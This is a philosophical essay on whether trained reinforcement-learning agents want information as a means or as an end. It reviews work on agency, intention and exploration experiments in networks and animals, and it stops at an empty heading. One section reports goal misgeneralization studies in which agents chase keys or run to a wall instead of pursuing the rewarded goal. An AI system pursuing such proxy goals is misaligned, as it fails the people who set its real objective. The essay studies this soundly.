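Quinn's Radioman has a state that combines with his beliefs to make him turn on radios. If he believes a button will turn one on, he presses it. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on a debate about AI and desire, explains why this doesn't seem to be enough for desire. Radioman sees no value or advantage in having the radios on, and whatever drives him has no connection to his other concerns, so the state doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn them on.

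A sceptic can argue that neither robot wants anything. The bonus agent opens cabinets, but nothing else in it makes opening them matter. The learned explorer's behaviour seems more sensible because opening cabinets helps it collect tokens, but it doesn't spend the tokens and has no other concerns they could serve.

The reward theory of desire was supposed to handle Radioman, since his disposition to turn on radios involves no reward. In a footnote, Pober raises a harder version of the case, in which Radioman's reward system produces the right kind of signal when he turns on a radio and at no other time. The theory implies that this man does want the radios on. Anyone who finds this as odd as the original case will conclude that a learning signal doesn't supply what Radioman lacked. An agent trained only on an exploration bonus closely resembles him, so this version casts doubt on the theory's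 clearest example of a machine with a final desire for novelty.

### Agency without desire

A sceptic who denies that the robots want anything can still call them agents. Butlin argues that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs selectively, through a process that is sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function must be to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. An image classifier fails this test because its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. A program that learns Atari games by reinforcement passes because it learns to make moves that score nothing themselves but lead to places where it can score.

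Both robots also meet Butlin's definition of an agent. Networks trained on bandit problems are less clear, because Butlin says that programs for solving these problems are generally not agents. Pulling an arm doesn't change the arms, so the program has no effects on its surroundings to exploit. But a learned explorer's pull does change its next input, which shows the reward from that pull, and the outer loop favours pulls whose results help with later ones. Butlin doesn't discuss such networks, but they seem to meet the definition.

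On Butlin's account, a system with this kind of history also has a goal, meaning a standard by which its activity succeeds or fails. The heart can also succeed or fail by a standard, but it has only a function, because it didn't come to beat by learning what its beats would lead to. Butlin does not intend this account to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

According to the slides, Butlin proposes two further conditions for desire in a 2024 paper on language agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their actions. The first is that the desire plays a part in practical reasoning, so that the process that selects actions counts as successful only if it picks actions that serve the system's objectives. The second is that the way the system acquires and revises its desires should tend to make them fit together, for example by basing them all on a common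 reward signal, or by letting frustration prompt the system to revise desires that conflict. In people, reflection helps desires fit together.

Butlin's test case is a simulated town whose 25 characters are language agents. They count as agents but fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals. Their periodic reflection changes their memories but not their goals.

The two robots do better in one respect, because each learned its habits from a single signal. For the bonus agent, that signal was a total covering both tokens and novelty, and during training it would have stopped pursuing either one if the pursuit had lowered the total. But neither robot can revise its goals after training, and neither could ever endorse or reject them. Whether either robot meets the first condition depends on what happens inside its network when it chooses.

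### Does this ask too much?

A fox can't reflect on its hunger and approve of it. If desire requires reflection, the sceptic's argument rules out foxes and babies as well as robots, and most people will reject the requirement for that reason. A similar question in the slides is whether Butlin's conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of human desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the philosophers on the other side of the debate, argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on almost every leading theory of the mind. They think anyone who adds a further condition should have a reason for it other than excluding machines.

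Butlin may not count everything that motivates animals as a desire. Butlin's 2017 paper *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (abstract on PhilPeople) draws a sharp line between desires and basic drives such as the drive for food. On that account, the fox's hunger isn't a desire, although the fox may have desires as well. A built-in pull towards novelty could also be a drive rather than a desire.

The objection is also weaker against the parts of Butlin's second condition that don't involve reflection. Animals have reward systems that let them weigh food against water, and they stop pursuing things that keep disappointing them. A sceptic could drop the reflection requirement, keep the others, and still have grounds for doubting that a frozen robot qualifies.

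In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A system has goals in the minimal sense if describing it as having them helps people predict, understand or control what it does. By this standard, every living thing has goals, including bacteria, and so do chess programs. To be goal-directed to a higher degree, a system must represent how good various outcomes are, separately represent which actions lead to them, and combine the two when it chooses. A system that has only learned which actions tend to turn out well, without representing what they bring about, acts from habit.

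A sceptic who thinks that robots have no desires in any richer sense still has to explain which of two trained networks would give up a token to look at information it can't use, because calling both mindless doesn't predict this.

### What freezing does to a desire

The reward theory has a problem of its own with deployed agents. It ties desire to the signal that drives learning, and neither robot receives such a signal once its weights are frozen.

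Part of the difficulty is only apparent, because Schroeder's theory is about standing desires, which people have even while asleep or under anaesthetic. Pober compares such a desire to a light bulb wired to a switch, which is ready to light up even if no one has pressed the switch. A frozen robot might be in the same condition, with its learning signal off but able to return.

Whether a robot keeps the wiring for learning after its weights are frozen depends on how the engineers froze them. They might leave the training program connected and set the size of each weight change to zero, which keeps the wiring in place. More often, they copy the finished weights onto the robot without the training program, so the wiring is gone. The two robots would behave identically in every room, yet under the theory only one of them could have a desire. It seems strange that what a robot wants should depend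 on whether an unused program is attached to it.

Pober's revised theory doesn't avoid this problem, because a robot that has lost its training program is also no longer ready to learn from signs of reward. Its value estimates may still rise when it sees a promising cabinet, but it no longer learns from those increases.

The alternative is to appeal to the robot's history. Butlin considers two definitions of an agent. On the first, an agent must be able to learn from the instrumental value of its actions, so a frozen system, which can no longer learn, has stopped being an agent. Butlin prefers the second, on which an agent is anything that performs actions, and an action is an output that results from the right kind of learning. Frozen systems still qualify under this definition, which also implies that a system becomes an agent gradually as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

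By the same reasoning, a reward theorist could say that a frozen robot wants whatever its training rewarded. The bonus agent would then want tokens and novelty, and the learned explorer would want only tokens, as the means-only view holds.

But on Butlin's account, two systems that are the same inside can differ in whether they are agents, because of their histories. Butlin accepts that a perfect copy of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Butlin also denies that a network trained to copy another agent's choices is an agent, even if it behaves exactly like the original, because its training compared each output with a correct answer and took no account of consequences. On this view, the bandit network that Duan and colleagues trained to copy the Gittins index would not be an agent, although it explored better than the one they trained by reinforcement.

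Inferring an agent's wants only from what training rewarded also rules out in advance that it could have come to want anything else. If the learned explorer had come to want open doors for their own sake, this approach would still imply that it wanted tokens.

### Learning that continues in memory

Freezing the weights stops only the outer loop, and the learned explorer still uses its memory to learn from reward. Butlin makes a related point in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, slides for a talk at a UMass Amherst symposium in May 2026. The talk is about states that feel good or bad, so it is only indirectly relevant to desire.

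In ordinary training, the reward arrives after the network has turned its input into an action, so it can change the weights for next time but not how the network handled that input. Butlin contrasts this with algorithm distillation, which trains a network to imitate another program's progress as it learns. The resulting network can connect earlier rewards with earlier actions and change how it acts without changing its weights. A learned explorer can do this too. Butlin concludes that there is no reason to think a system must still be undergoing reinforcement learning to have states that evaluate things.

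If the inner loop is a kind of reward learning, the reward theory could apply to it directly. The robot collects a token from the cabinet, the reward changes its memory, and the robot goes back to the cabinet on the next visit. On this reading, the frozen robot wants tokens, because tokens drive its remaining learning. It would want information as such only if new information also had this effect on its later choices.

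Even the claim about tokens is doubtful, because reward may not reinforce actions in the inner loop. In Wang and colleagues' bandit task, the trained network pulls the informative eleventh arm once, uses the size of the reward to identify another arm, and moves to that arm. If the reward had reinforced the first pull, the network would have been more likely to pull the eleventh arm again.

A thought experiment supports the same point. Suppose engineers reverse the sign of the reward in a network's input, so that a token worth +1 appears as −1, but still use the true reward in the outer loop. The network should learn just as well, since the reversed number carries the same information, and it will go back to places where it received −1. So the number in the input has no positive or negative force of its own, and the network's response to it comes from the outer loop's training.

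In a bandit problem, the inner loop could consist entirely of something like belief. An ideal agent only has to remember how often each arm has and hasn't produced a reward, and a fixed rule then selects an arm based on these records. If the frozen network contains a desire, it is probably in this rule rather than in the learning. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out what the rule is for.

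### Comparing a trained network with an ideal agent

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, did this for networks small enough to compare with an exact solution. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit problems, all in blocks of 20 steps. The networks had recurrent memory, and those for the bandits learned only from task reward. They trained each network ten times from different starting weights and compared it with a Bayes-optimal agent, the ideal agent that weighs up what it might learn.

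They first compared behaviour. In the bandits, they measured the difference between the rewards that the two agents collected,

$$d = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{\text{Opt}} - r_t^{\text{RNN}}\right)\right|$$

where $K$ is the number of blocks, $T$ the number of steps in each, and Opt and RNN stand for the ideal agent and the network. After training, the difference almost vanished. In the examples they illustrate, the network continued to match the ideal agent over 30 steps, although it had trained on only 20. The training runs differed at first and then all approached the same behaviour.

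This measure detects only differences that affect reward. If two arms look equally good and a network always picks the one it has less information about, $d$ stays at zero. The result therefore rules out a preference for information that loses much reward in these tasks, but not a mild preference that only breaks ties.

The researchers then asked whether the network and the ideal agent work in the same way. Both have a memory state $s$ that changes with each input $x$. Let $g$ be the rule that updates the memory and $f$ the rule that produces the output. One machine, $M$, simulates another, $N$, if some translation $\phi$ turns states of $N$ into states of $M$ such that

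$$\phi\big(g_N(x, s)\big) = g_M\big(x, \phi(s)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad f_N(x, s) = f_M\big(x, \phi(s)\big)$$

The first equation means that updating the memory and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then updating it. The second means that the outputs agree. Since real networks never match exactly, Mikulik and colleagues trained a small extra network to do the translation and measured how much the states and outputs differed.

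The ideal agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the ideal agent, probably because they store more information than they need. The order of earlier tosses doesn't matter for predicting a coin, so the ideal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads. A network may be in different states after these two sequences, since nothing in its training penalises the extra detail.

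The states of untrained networks often matched the ideal agent's about as closely as those of trained ones, which weakens part of this evidence. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because a large network with random weights keeps a distinct trace of almost everything it receives, from which a translator can recover the relevant facts. Finding information in a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. The agreement between outputs is better evidence, because an untrained network has not learned how to use its memory.

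The study supports the idea that a trained explorer has something like beliefs about how much reward each arm gives. It gives less support to the idea that the network also has a belief about means, such as that pulling an unfamiliar arm will help it get more reward later. The ideal agent in the bandits picks the arm with the highest Gittins index, which already accounts for what another pull might reveal. Since the benefit of learning is calculated beforehand, a network that resembles this agent could have stored the result without representing why unfamiliar arms are worth trying.

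Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks whose ideal solution they could calculate, and they warn that in harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to find it. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent to ambiguity: it treats a situation it knows nothing about just like one with known odds. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a modified training procedure that produced agents sensitive to ambiguity. Training can therefore give an agent an attitude to its own ignorance that the ideal agent lacks, but it would take more to show that this attitude is a desire for information.

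### Planning without a built-in planner

The case that a network acts for a reason is stronger if the network predicts what an action will lead to when choosing whether to take it. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* takes this view of systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead through possible actions. Most learned explorers have no such search built in, but training might produce something similar.

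*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network has no built-in planner, but it has a recurrent memory that it updates several times before each move. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions showed routes that the player had not yet taken.

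The researchers then altered the activity to represent a different route, and the player tended to follow it. This is stronger evidence than the readings alone, because it shows that the represented route influences what the network does. The plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the network became able to benefit from extra computing time before moving.

The player sees the whole board in Sokoban, so these plans involve moving boxes, never gathering information. The result still makes it more plausible that a learned explorer could represent the later use of information. To show that one does, researchers would have to find a plan to look in the cabinet and then make a choice that depends on what is there.

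### A definition of an instrumental goal

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies whether or not a machine has desires in any richer sense. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants, but would be just as happy not to if they were certain to grow anyway. By this definition, she intends to make them grow by watering them.

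The definition separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would be less keen to start the fire if the money were guaranteed anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because guaranteeing its destruction would not make him any less keen. The definition also counts means as intended, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were sure to turn up anyway.

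Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, but would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore lets an agent intend a set of outcomes together, as long as no smaller set would make the alternative just as good. It also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends them, so that lucky accidents don't count.

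Ward and colleagues formalise this for a single decision, so the two-box example, with a sure 0.6 in Box A and either 1 or 0 in Box B, needs a small change to fit. The agent makes only the first of two choices. A simple program makes the second, opening B if the agent knows that it is full and A otherwise. Compare an agent that cares only about task reward with one that also values knowing what is in B as much as 0.2 points:

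| First choice | Cares only about reward | Also values knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Open B | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Open A | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Open A, and learn what is in B anyway | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Open A, and get the same second reward as after opening B, without learning what is in B | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Both agents open B. Under the definition, both intend to find out what is in it, because opening A would be at least as good if they were going to learn B's contents anyway. The definition doesn't settle whether the learned explorer intends to get this information as a means or as an end.

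The last row does distinguish them. For the agent that cares only about reward, a guaranteed second reward makes opening A at least as good, so it no longer needs to look. For the other agent, opening A is then worth 1.4, still less than the 1.5 from opening B. The later reward is only part of its reason. (The test would miss a desire worth less than 0.1, since opening A brings in 0.1 more on the first choice.)

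The calculation assumes that someone knows what each agent values. Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on behaviour, and prove that it agrees with the first if the agent responds optimally to changes in its situation and adapts only to gain utility. A frozen network may not meet these conditions. If it was trained without guaranteed rewards, it might open B only because it had not learned what the guarantee meant.

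### What an internal finding would show

Looking inside could help, because researchers can change what the network represents without relying on it to understand a new situation. Suppose they had found the part of a learned explorer's activity that records what it knows about B, and the part that represents how much reward it expects later. They could then alter each one just before the first of several choices between the original two boxes:

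| Change to the network's activity | Wants information as a means | Wants information as an end | Has only a routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It represents B as known to be empty | Opens A | Opens A | Opens B |
| It represents later reward as the same whatever it finds in B | Opens A | Opens B, if knowing is worth more than 0.1 to it | Opens B |

An agent that passed the first test and opened A in the second would be exploring because of what it expected to gain, so it would have the belief about means that the means-only view requires. If it still opened B in the second test, researchers could look in the network for a quantity that increased with how much the agent could learn and competed with expected reward in its choices. Such a quantity would be the best internal evidence that the agent wanted information as an end.

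An agent that had learned only a routine would open an unopened box when it saw one, and changing what the network knew or expected would make no difference. This would favour the sceptic on almost any theory. A sceptic who accepts Butlin's fuller conditions could still deny that either of the other two agents had a desire, on the grounds that a frozen network cannot revise what it pursues.

These tests are hard to carry out because the network may not store what it knows and what it expects in separate places, so changing one could disturb the other. If training has included the value of learning in a single number for each box, as the Gittins index does, there may be no separate expectation of later reward to alter. The network would then respond to what it knew about B, but it would contain no record of whether it was looking to get reward or just to know.

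## Does the exploring stop when information stops being useful?

Allport's student took up his subject because the college required it. He might never have opened a book on it otherwise, but that tells us only how his interest began. To find out whether he still studies because of the requirement, the college would have to drop the requirement now and see whether he keeps studying.

Researchers can test this in an artificial agent in two ways. They can train a new agent in an environment where exploring never increases its reward, which shows whether agents learn to explore because exploring is useful. Or they can take an agent that has already been trained, freeze its weights, and put it in a situation where information is no longer useful. Only the second test shows what a trained agent's exploring depends on now, but most of the relevant experiments on learned explorers use the first.

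### Retraining agents where exploring cannot pay

Rentschler and Roberts trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to estimate the value of each action from its record of earlier actions, observations and rewards. The two tasks were a bandit with three arms and Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in it, where reaching the goal in $t$ steps earned $1/t$. After each trial the task changed with probability $1/n$, so a block lasted $n$ trials on average.

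They then shortened the blocks or the agent's memory. A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and a score of 1 matches an agent that already knows the task:

| Training condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 30 trials, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 10 trials | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks of 3 trials | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks of 1 trial | 0.043 | −0.050 |
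| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |

A trial in Frozen Lake takes up more of the record than one pull of a bandit arm, so scores collapse at a larger memory size there than in the bandit task. With long blocks and a long memory, the bandit agent did better than Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that scored 0.614.

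Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploring disappears without repeated tasks or without memory. That may be true, but they measured it mainly by score, which shows whether exploring helped the agents rather than whether they explored. When every block lasts one trial, the bandit agent gets a single pull among arms it knows nothing about. No policy can beat random choice there, so an agent would score about 0 whether or not it was eager to try unfamiliar arms. An agent that explored and then forgot what it had found would also score about 0.

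The researchers also mapped where the agent went in one Frozen Lake grid. It spent about 9% of its steps in holes in the first three trials, but only about 0.2% from the eighth trial on, as it settled on a few paths. In some runs it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. This evidence is more direct, but the agent had already found what it needed, and even an agent that wanted information for its own sake might prefer a known reward to more exploring.

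### Counting the exploratory choices

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, counted exploratory choices directly. They trained RL² agents on a bandit with two arms. One arm always gave 0. The other had an average reward $\mu$ that changed from block to block and was −1 on average across blocks, with some noise on each pull. The best strategy is to pull the uncertain arm $n$ times and then stay with whichever arm looks better. Over a block of $T$ pulls, the best $n$ is

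$$n^{*} = \arg\max_n \Big(-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat{\mu}>0)\big]\Big)$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the agent's estimate after $n$ pulls. The first term is what exploring loses on average. The second is what the agent earns afterwards, if its estimate is above 0 and it therefore keeps pulling the uncertain arm.

Suppose $\mu$ has a standard deviation of 1 and a single pull reveals it exactly. That pull loses 1 point on average and adds about 0.083 points to each later pull, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 12 pulls remain after it. With more noise, the block must be longer for exploring to be worthwhile.

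To count exploration, Lange and Sprekeler tested the trained agents in blocks where the uncertain arm really did average −1, so every pull of it was exploratory. As the theory predicted, agents explored when doing so could raise their expected reward within the block, and always chose the sure arm when it couldn't. As blocks got longer, agents learned to explore under a wider range of conditions. Because the test counted exploratory pulls directly, it showed that the exploration itself was absent, not just its benefits.

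Near the boundary between exploring and not exploring, the outcome varied between training runs. The researchers trained 1,000 networks on the same task with different starting weights, in conditions where exploring was slightly better. Some networks never chose the uncertain arm, while others explored it and learned from the results. The same task reward can therefore produce agents that differ in whether they explore at all.

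All this supports the claim that the learned explorer came to explore because information was useful. Both sides of the dispute over whether it wants information as a means or as an end accept this. Even a miser who wants money for its own sake would presumably not have become one if he had grown up where money bought nothing.

### Exploring without credit for later trials

In one experiment, Rentschler and Roberts set the weight on later trials to zero during training, so each pull of a bandit arm counted only for its immediate reward, and the agent still explored. It did about as well as before in the bandit. In Frozen Lake, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above 0.

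They attribute this to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling is the bandit version of guessing where a goal is and walking there. Before each pull, the agent draws one plausible guess at each arm's chance of paying, then pulls the arm with the highest guess. Suppose arm A has paid 6 times in 10 pulls, while arm B has failed on its only pull. If every chance of paying was equally likely at the start, the best estimates are 0.58 for A and 0.33 for B, so an agent that followed the best estimates would choose A. A Thompson sampler would choose B about 19% of the time, because B's chance is still so uncertain after one pull that the guess for B is sometimes higher. As the agent learns more about B, its guesses vary less and it settles on the better arm.

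A network that predicts immediate reward would normally output an average rather than a random guess. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their model's estimates depend on small details of the long record in its memory, and so vary almost as random guesses would. When they gave the agent different random histories in otherwise identical bandits, its first choices varied but its later choices became more consistent. They acknowledge that they have no theory of why this happens.

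A simpler mechanism could explain part of the result. After arm B fails once, its estimate falls to 0.33, while the estimate for an untried arm stays at 0.5. An agent that always chose the arm with the highest estimate would therefore switch to the untried arm. This would look like exploration, even though the agent was only avoiding an arm that had failed.

On either explanation, the agent doesn't seem to be exploring to get information, either as a means or as an end. Information isn't a means here, because neither mechanism accounts for what the agent could do with it later. A Thompson sampler would pull B 19% of the time even on its last pull. Information doesn't seem to be an end either, because the agent tries an unfamiliar arm only when that arm happens to look like the best source of reward.

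Wang and colleagues' bandit with an informative eleventh arm would distinguish a Thompson sampler from an agent that wants information. One of the first ten arms yields 5. The eleventh never yields more than 1, but it shows which arm yields the 5. A Thompson sampler would never pull the eleventh arm, because no guess consistent with these facts makes it look best. An agent that wanted information, as a means or as an end, would have a reason to pull it. A Thompson sampler's exploration is a by-product of uncertainty about reward, and a test that only counted choices of unfamiliar arms could easily mistake it for a desire to know.

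### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have a standard test of whether a trained animal acts for the sake of a reward. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. They then taught one group to dislike the food from the lever and a control group to dislike the other food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the researchers did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill after eating.

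The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced any food. Those that had come to dislike the food from the lever pressed less than the control group. No food arrived during the test, so they couldn't have learned from it that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have combined what they already knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The control group had an equally strong aversion, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

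Pressing the lever was therefore at least partly a means of getting the food. But López, Soto and Bura (2016) report that after enough training, rats may keep pressing out of habit regardless of the food's current value. They also cite one study with a contrary result. A network trained for billions of steps could similarly keep exploring out of habit after information stops being useful.

Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After the sugar had become associated with illness, the rats did less of the second action but as much of the first as before. They cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test and found that they now disliked it. Exploring is usually an early step towards a reward, so an agent that explores only to get a reward might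 still go on exploring for a while after the reward has lost its value.

Researchers couldn't run the same test on a frozen agent just by cutting off the reward signal, because the agent also needs that signal as evidence about what its actions achieve. They would have to use an agent that had trained with several kinds of token whose values changed from block to block. They could then let the agent learn, somewhere without cabinets, that the kind of token found in cabinets was now worthless, and see whether it still looked inside them.

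### When only one choice remains

The horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, makes information useless in a simpler way. A player chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts are fixed but unknown. The first four plays are forced and show the player either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. The player then has either one free choice or six.

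*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that only a player with six choices can use what the first choice reveals. Researchers therefore compare the first free choice in the two conditions. If the player has seen one machine more often than the other, choosing the less familiar one counts as directed exploration. If the player has seen both equally often, choosing the one that looks worse counts as random exploration.

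*The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that people do more of both when they have six choices. With six choices, they are also indifferent between the machines at a lower apparent payout from the less familiar one. This shows that much of people's exploring depends on how useful it is.

Researchers usually measure the increase from one choice to six in order to remove stable individual preferences, such as a liking for uncertain options. But a desire for information as an end would also be a stable preference, present with one choice as well as six, so subtracting the one-choice result would remove it too. Researchers looking for this desire would need the one-choice result itself. If a player were indifferent between the machines when the less familiar one looked 3 points worse, and nothing else drew the player to it,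 seeing another result from it would be worth 3 points to that player for its own sake.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, gave the horizon task to learned explorers. They trained about a hundred RL² networks with different limits on the number of bits needed to store them. Each network received a separate input indicating whether it had one choice or six. Both directed and random exploration increased when the networks had six choices. The number of choices accounted for about 20% of the variation in directed exploration and 3% of the variation in random exploration. Networks with higher storage limits adjusted their directed exploration more, much as older participants did in a study of 147 people aged 12 to 28.

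This is close to a last-trial test on a finished agent, because the same frozen network explored less when information was less useful. The result has two weaknesses as evidence about whether the network seeks information as an end. Binz and Schulz analysed the difference between the two conditions, so they could have missed a preference for the unfamiliar that was equally strong in both. Their training also included many games with a single choice, and it directly favoured networks that ignored the value of learning in those games. A network could therefore have learned one rule for each setting of the input without representing why the number of choices matters. A better test would make information useless in a way the network hadn't met before.

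Lange and Sprekeler came closer to that. They trained agents in a grid with a small reward in a fixed place, a medium one in any of 5 places and a large one in any of 11, then gave the trained agents more or less time than they had in training. The agents did worse the more the time differed. Each had trained with only one amount of time and had no chance to learn what a different amount would mean, so we can infer little from its failures about what it wanted. Some agents did respond to the time left when the total was the same as in training. An agent that had been collecting the large reward would switch to the small one when it could no longer reach the large one in time, but this changed how it collected reward rather than how much it explored.

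*CogBench* (2024) includes the horizon task in a set of psychological tests for large language models. Any exploring these models did with one choice left could come from their training on human writing.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

In the room with the cabinet, would an agent give up a token to learn something it can't use? Many animals do something similar. Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024) call such information noninstrumental in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, and give the example of wanting to know the outcome of a future event that one can't change.

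*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* describes pigeons that preferred an option giving two food pellets on average to one that always gave three. The two-pellet option came with a signal showing how much food was coming, but the birds could not act on it. Starlings accepted a lower chance of food in return for a similar signal. In other experiments, rats, monkeys and people also accepted less reward in return for advance information.

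The review *To know or not to know?* describes several explanations for why the animals give something up for information that brings no further reward, so their choice may be weaker evidence of a final desire for information than it looks. The animals may be curious, in the sense that they want to reduce uncertainty. They may instead be drawn to the signal for good news because food has so often followed it, or they may enjoy looking forward to the food once they know it is coming. Or the preference may come from a habit of mind that helps animals find food in the wild, where information is usually useful, but doesn't help them in the laboratory.

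Experiments have partly separated these explanations. In *The value of what's to come*, people chose whether to find out immediately if a picture would be rewarding, then waited up to 40 seconds for the picture. They tended to prefer finding out, which the study attributes to the pleasure of anticipation. Like Dealy's Tom, who wanted Judy to answer "Yes", people who enjoy anticipation want good news, and they seek information to get it.

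The experiment in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* tested whether monkeys misunderstood the task. A first cue showed a monkey how likely it was to get a reward. The monkey could then search a display with its eyes for a second cue that showed the outcome. Monkeys searched even when the first cue had already made the outcome certain. Their licking showed that they knew what to expect whether or not they found the second cue, so they probably didn't think the reward depended on finding it. A desire for information can't explain these redundant searches either, though it may explain the searches that did reduce uncertainty.

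The possibility of a misapplied habit matters most for the learned explorer, because training rewarded it for seeking information in situations where information usually helped. If it gave up reward for useless information, it may have treated the new situation like the old ones.

Not all animals give up reward for advance news they can't use. *To know or not to know?* reports that one species of fish showed no preference for advance news, even though it had learned what the signals meant, and that birds seem less sensitive than mammals to the reward they lose. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* describes a gap between standard theories, in which useless information has no value, and the behavior of animals that do give up reward for it.

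### Keys without chests

The best-known experiment on whether a trained agent keeps pursuing a means that is no longer useful involves keys rather than information. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by walking over it. If it walked over a chest while carrying a key, the chest opened and one key was used up. The agent earned reward only for opening chests.

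Every training maze had twice as many chests as keys, so each key was useful. After training on 100,000 mazes, the agent faced new ones with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay reduced its discounted reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the trial trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory, in the corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. Its average reward was much lower than in training, but Koch and colleagues don't report how many unnecessary keys it collected.

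Koch and colleagues describe the agent as having learned the goal of collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Collecting keys may have been an easier goal to learn because the agent encounters keys more often than it receives reward. They say that an agent has a goal when describing it that way helps people predict its behaviour. This doesn't imply that the agent represents the goal or wants keys for their own sake, the way Mill's miser wants money.

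The agent could instead have been wrong about how useful keys were. In training it never had more keys than it needed, so a rule such as "get every key" carried no penalty, and the agent had no occasion to learn when to stop. A person who had always been short of keys might also collect too many at first, but would soon notice the unused ones. This agent's network had no memory and saw one frame at a time. The inventory showed how many keys it was carrying, but it could not learn during a trial that the extra ones were useless.

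The agent's attempts to reach the inventory are evidence against both explanations, because an agent that wanted more keys, whether as a means or as an end, would have no reason to chase keys it already had. It may have been drawn to anything that looked like a key, which would make it more like the robot that keeps pulling at a stuck door than like a miser.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training may not settle whether an agent wants something as a means or as an end. It compares the true goal, opening chests, with a second goal that also rewards collecting keys. In mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals would produce similar behavior, because even an agent that valued keys would eventually use them on chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that valued keys would make long detours to collect them all. Similarly, a desire for information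 as an end could go unnoticed wherever information is nearly always useful.

In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the far right of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. The higher the percentage, the less often agents ran past the coin in the test. By analogy, a few training rooms where looking was useless and reduced the agent's reward might be enough to remove a preference for looking.

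The coin experiment also shows that an agent's value estimates can be a poor guide to what it wants. The estimates were highest when the agent stood at the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases. The part of the network that estimated value and the part that chose actions had learned different things. A learned explorer could likewise keep looking for information after its value estimates stopped assigning any value to it.

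### Which tests remain to be done

Four tests would show most directly whether a trained agent's learned exploration still depends on information being useful: giving it only one trial, telling it the answer beforehand, making the reward worthless, or penalizing it for acquiring information it can't use.

Binz and Schulz's experiment is the closest to a last-trial test. Researchers could also run one on AdA, because its inputs include how many trials and how much time remain, but its developers compared only its first-trial scores in blocks of different lengths.

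A test could tell the agent the answer and check whether it stops exploring. AdA's demonstrations partly tell the agent the answer, and Ward and colleagues' definition of intention provides a formal basis for such a test. But the test would not show whether the agent had wanted the answer as a means or as an end, because it would stop looking in both cases.

No known study has made the reward worthless to a learned explorer, or required the explorer to give up reward for information it can't use. In Wang and colleagues' task, an agent that pulls the eleventh arm gives up some reward, but it recovers the loss by using what it learns. Norman and Clune showed that agents often fail to learn to give up reward even for useful information. An agent that won't give up reward for useless information may therefore not want it, or may never have learned to give up reward for any information.

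### A decisive experiment

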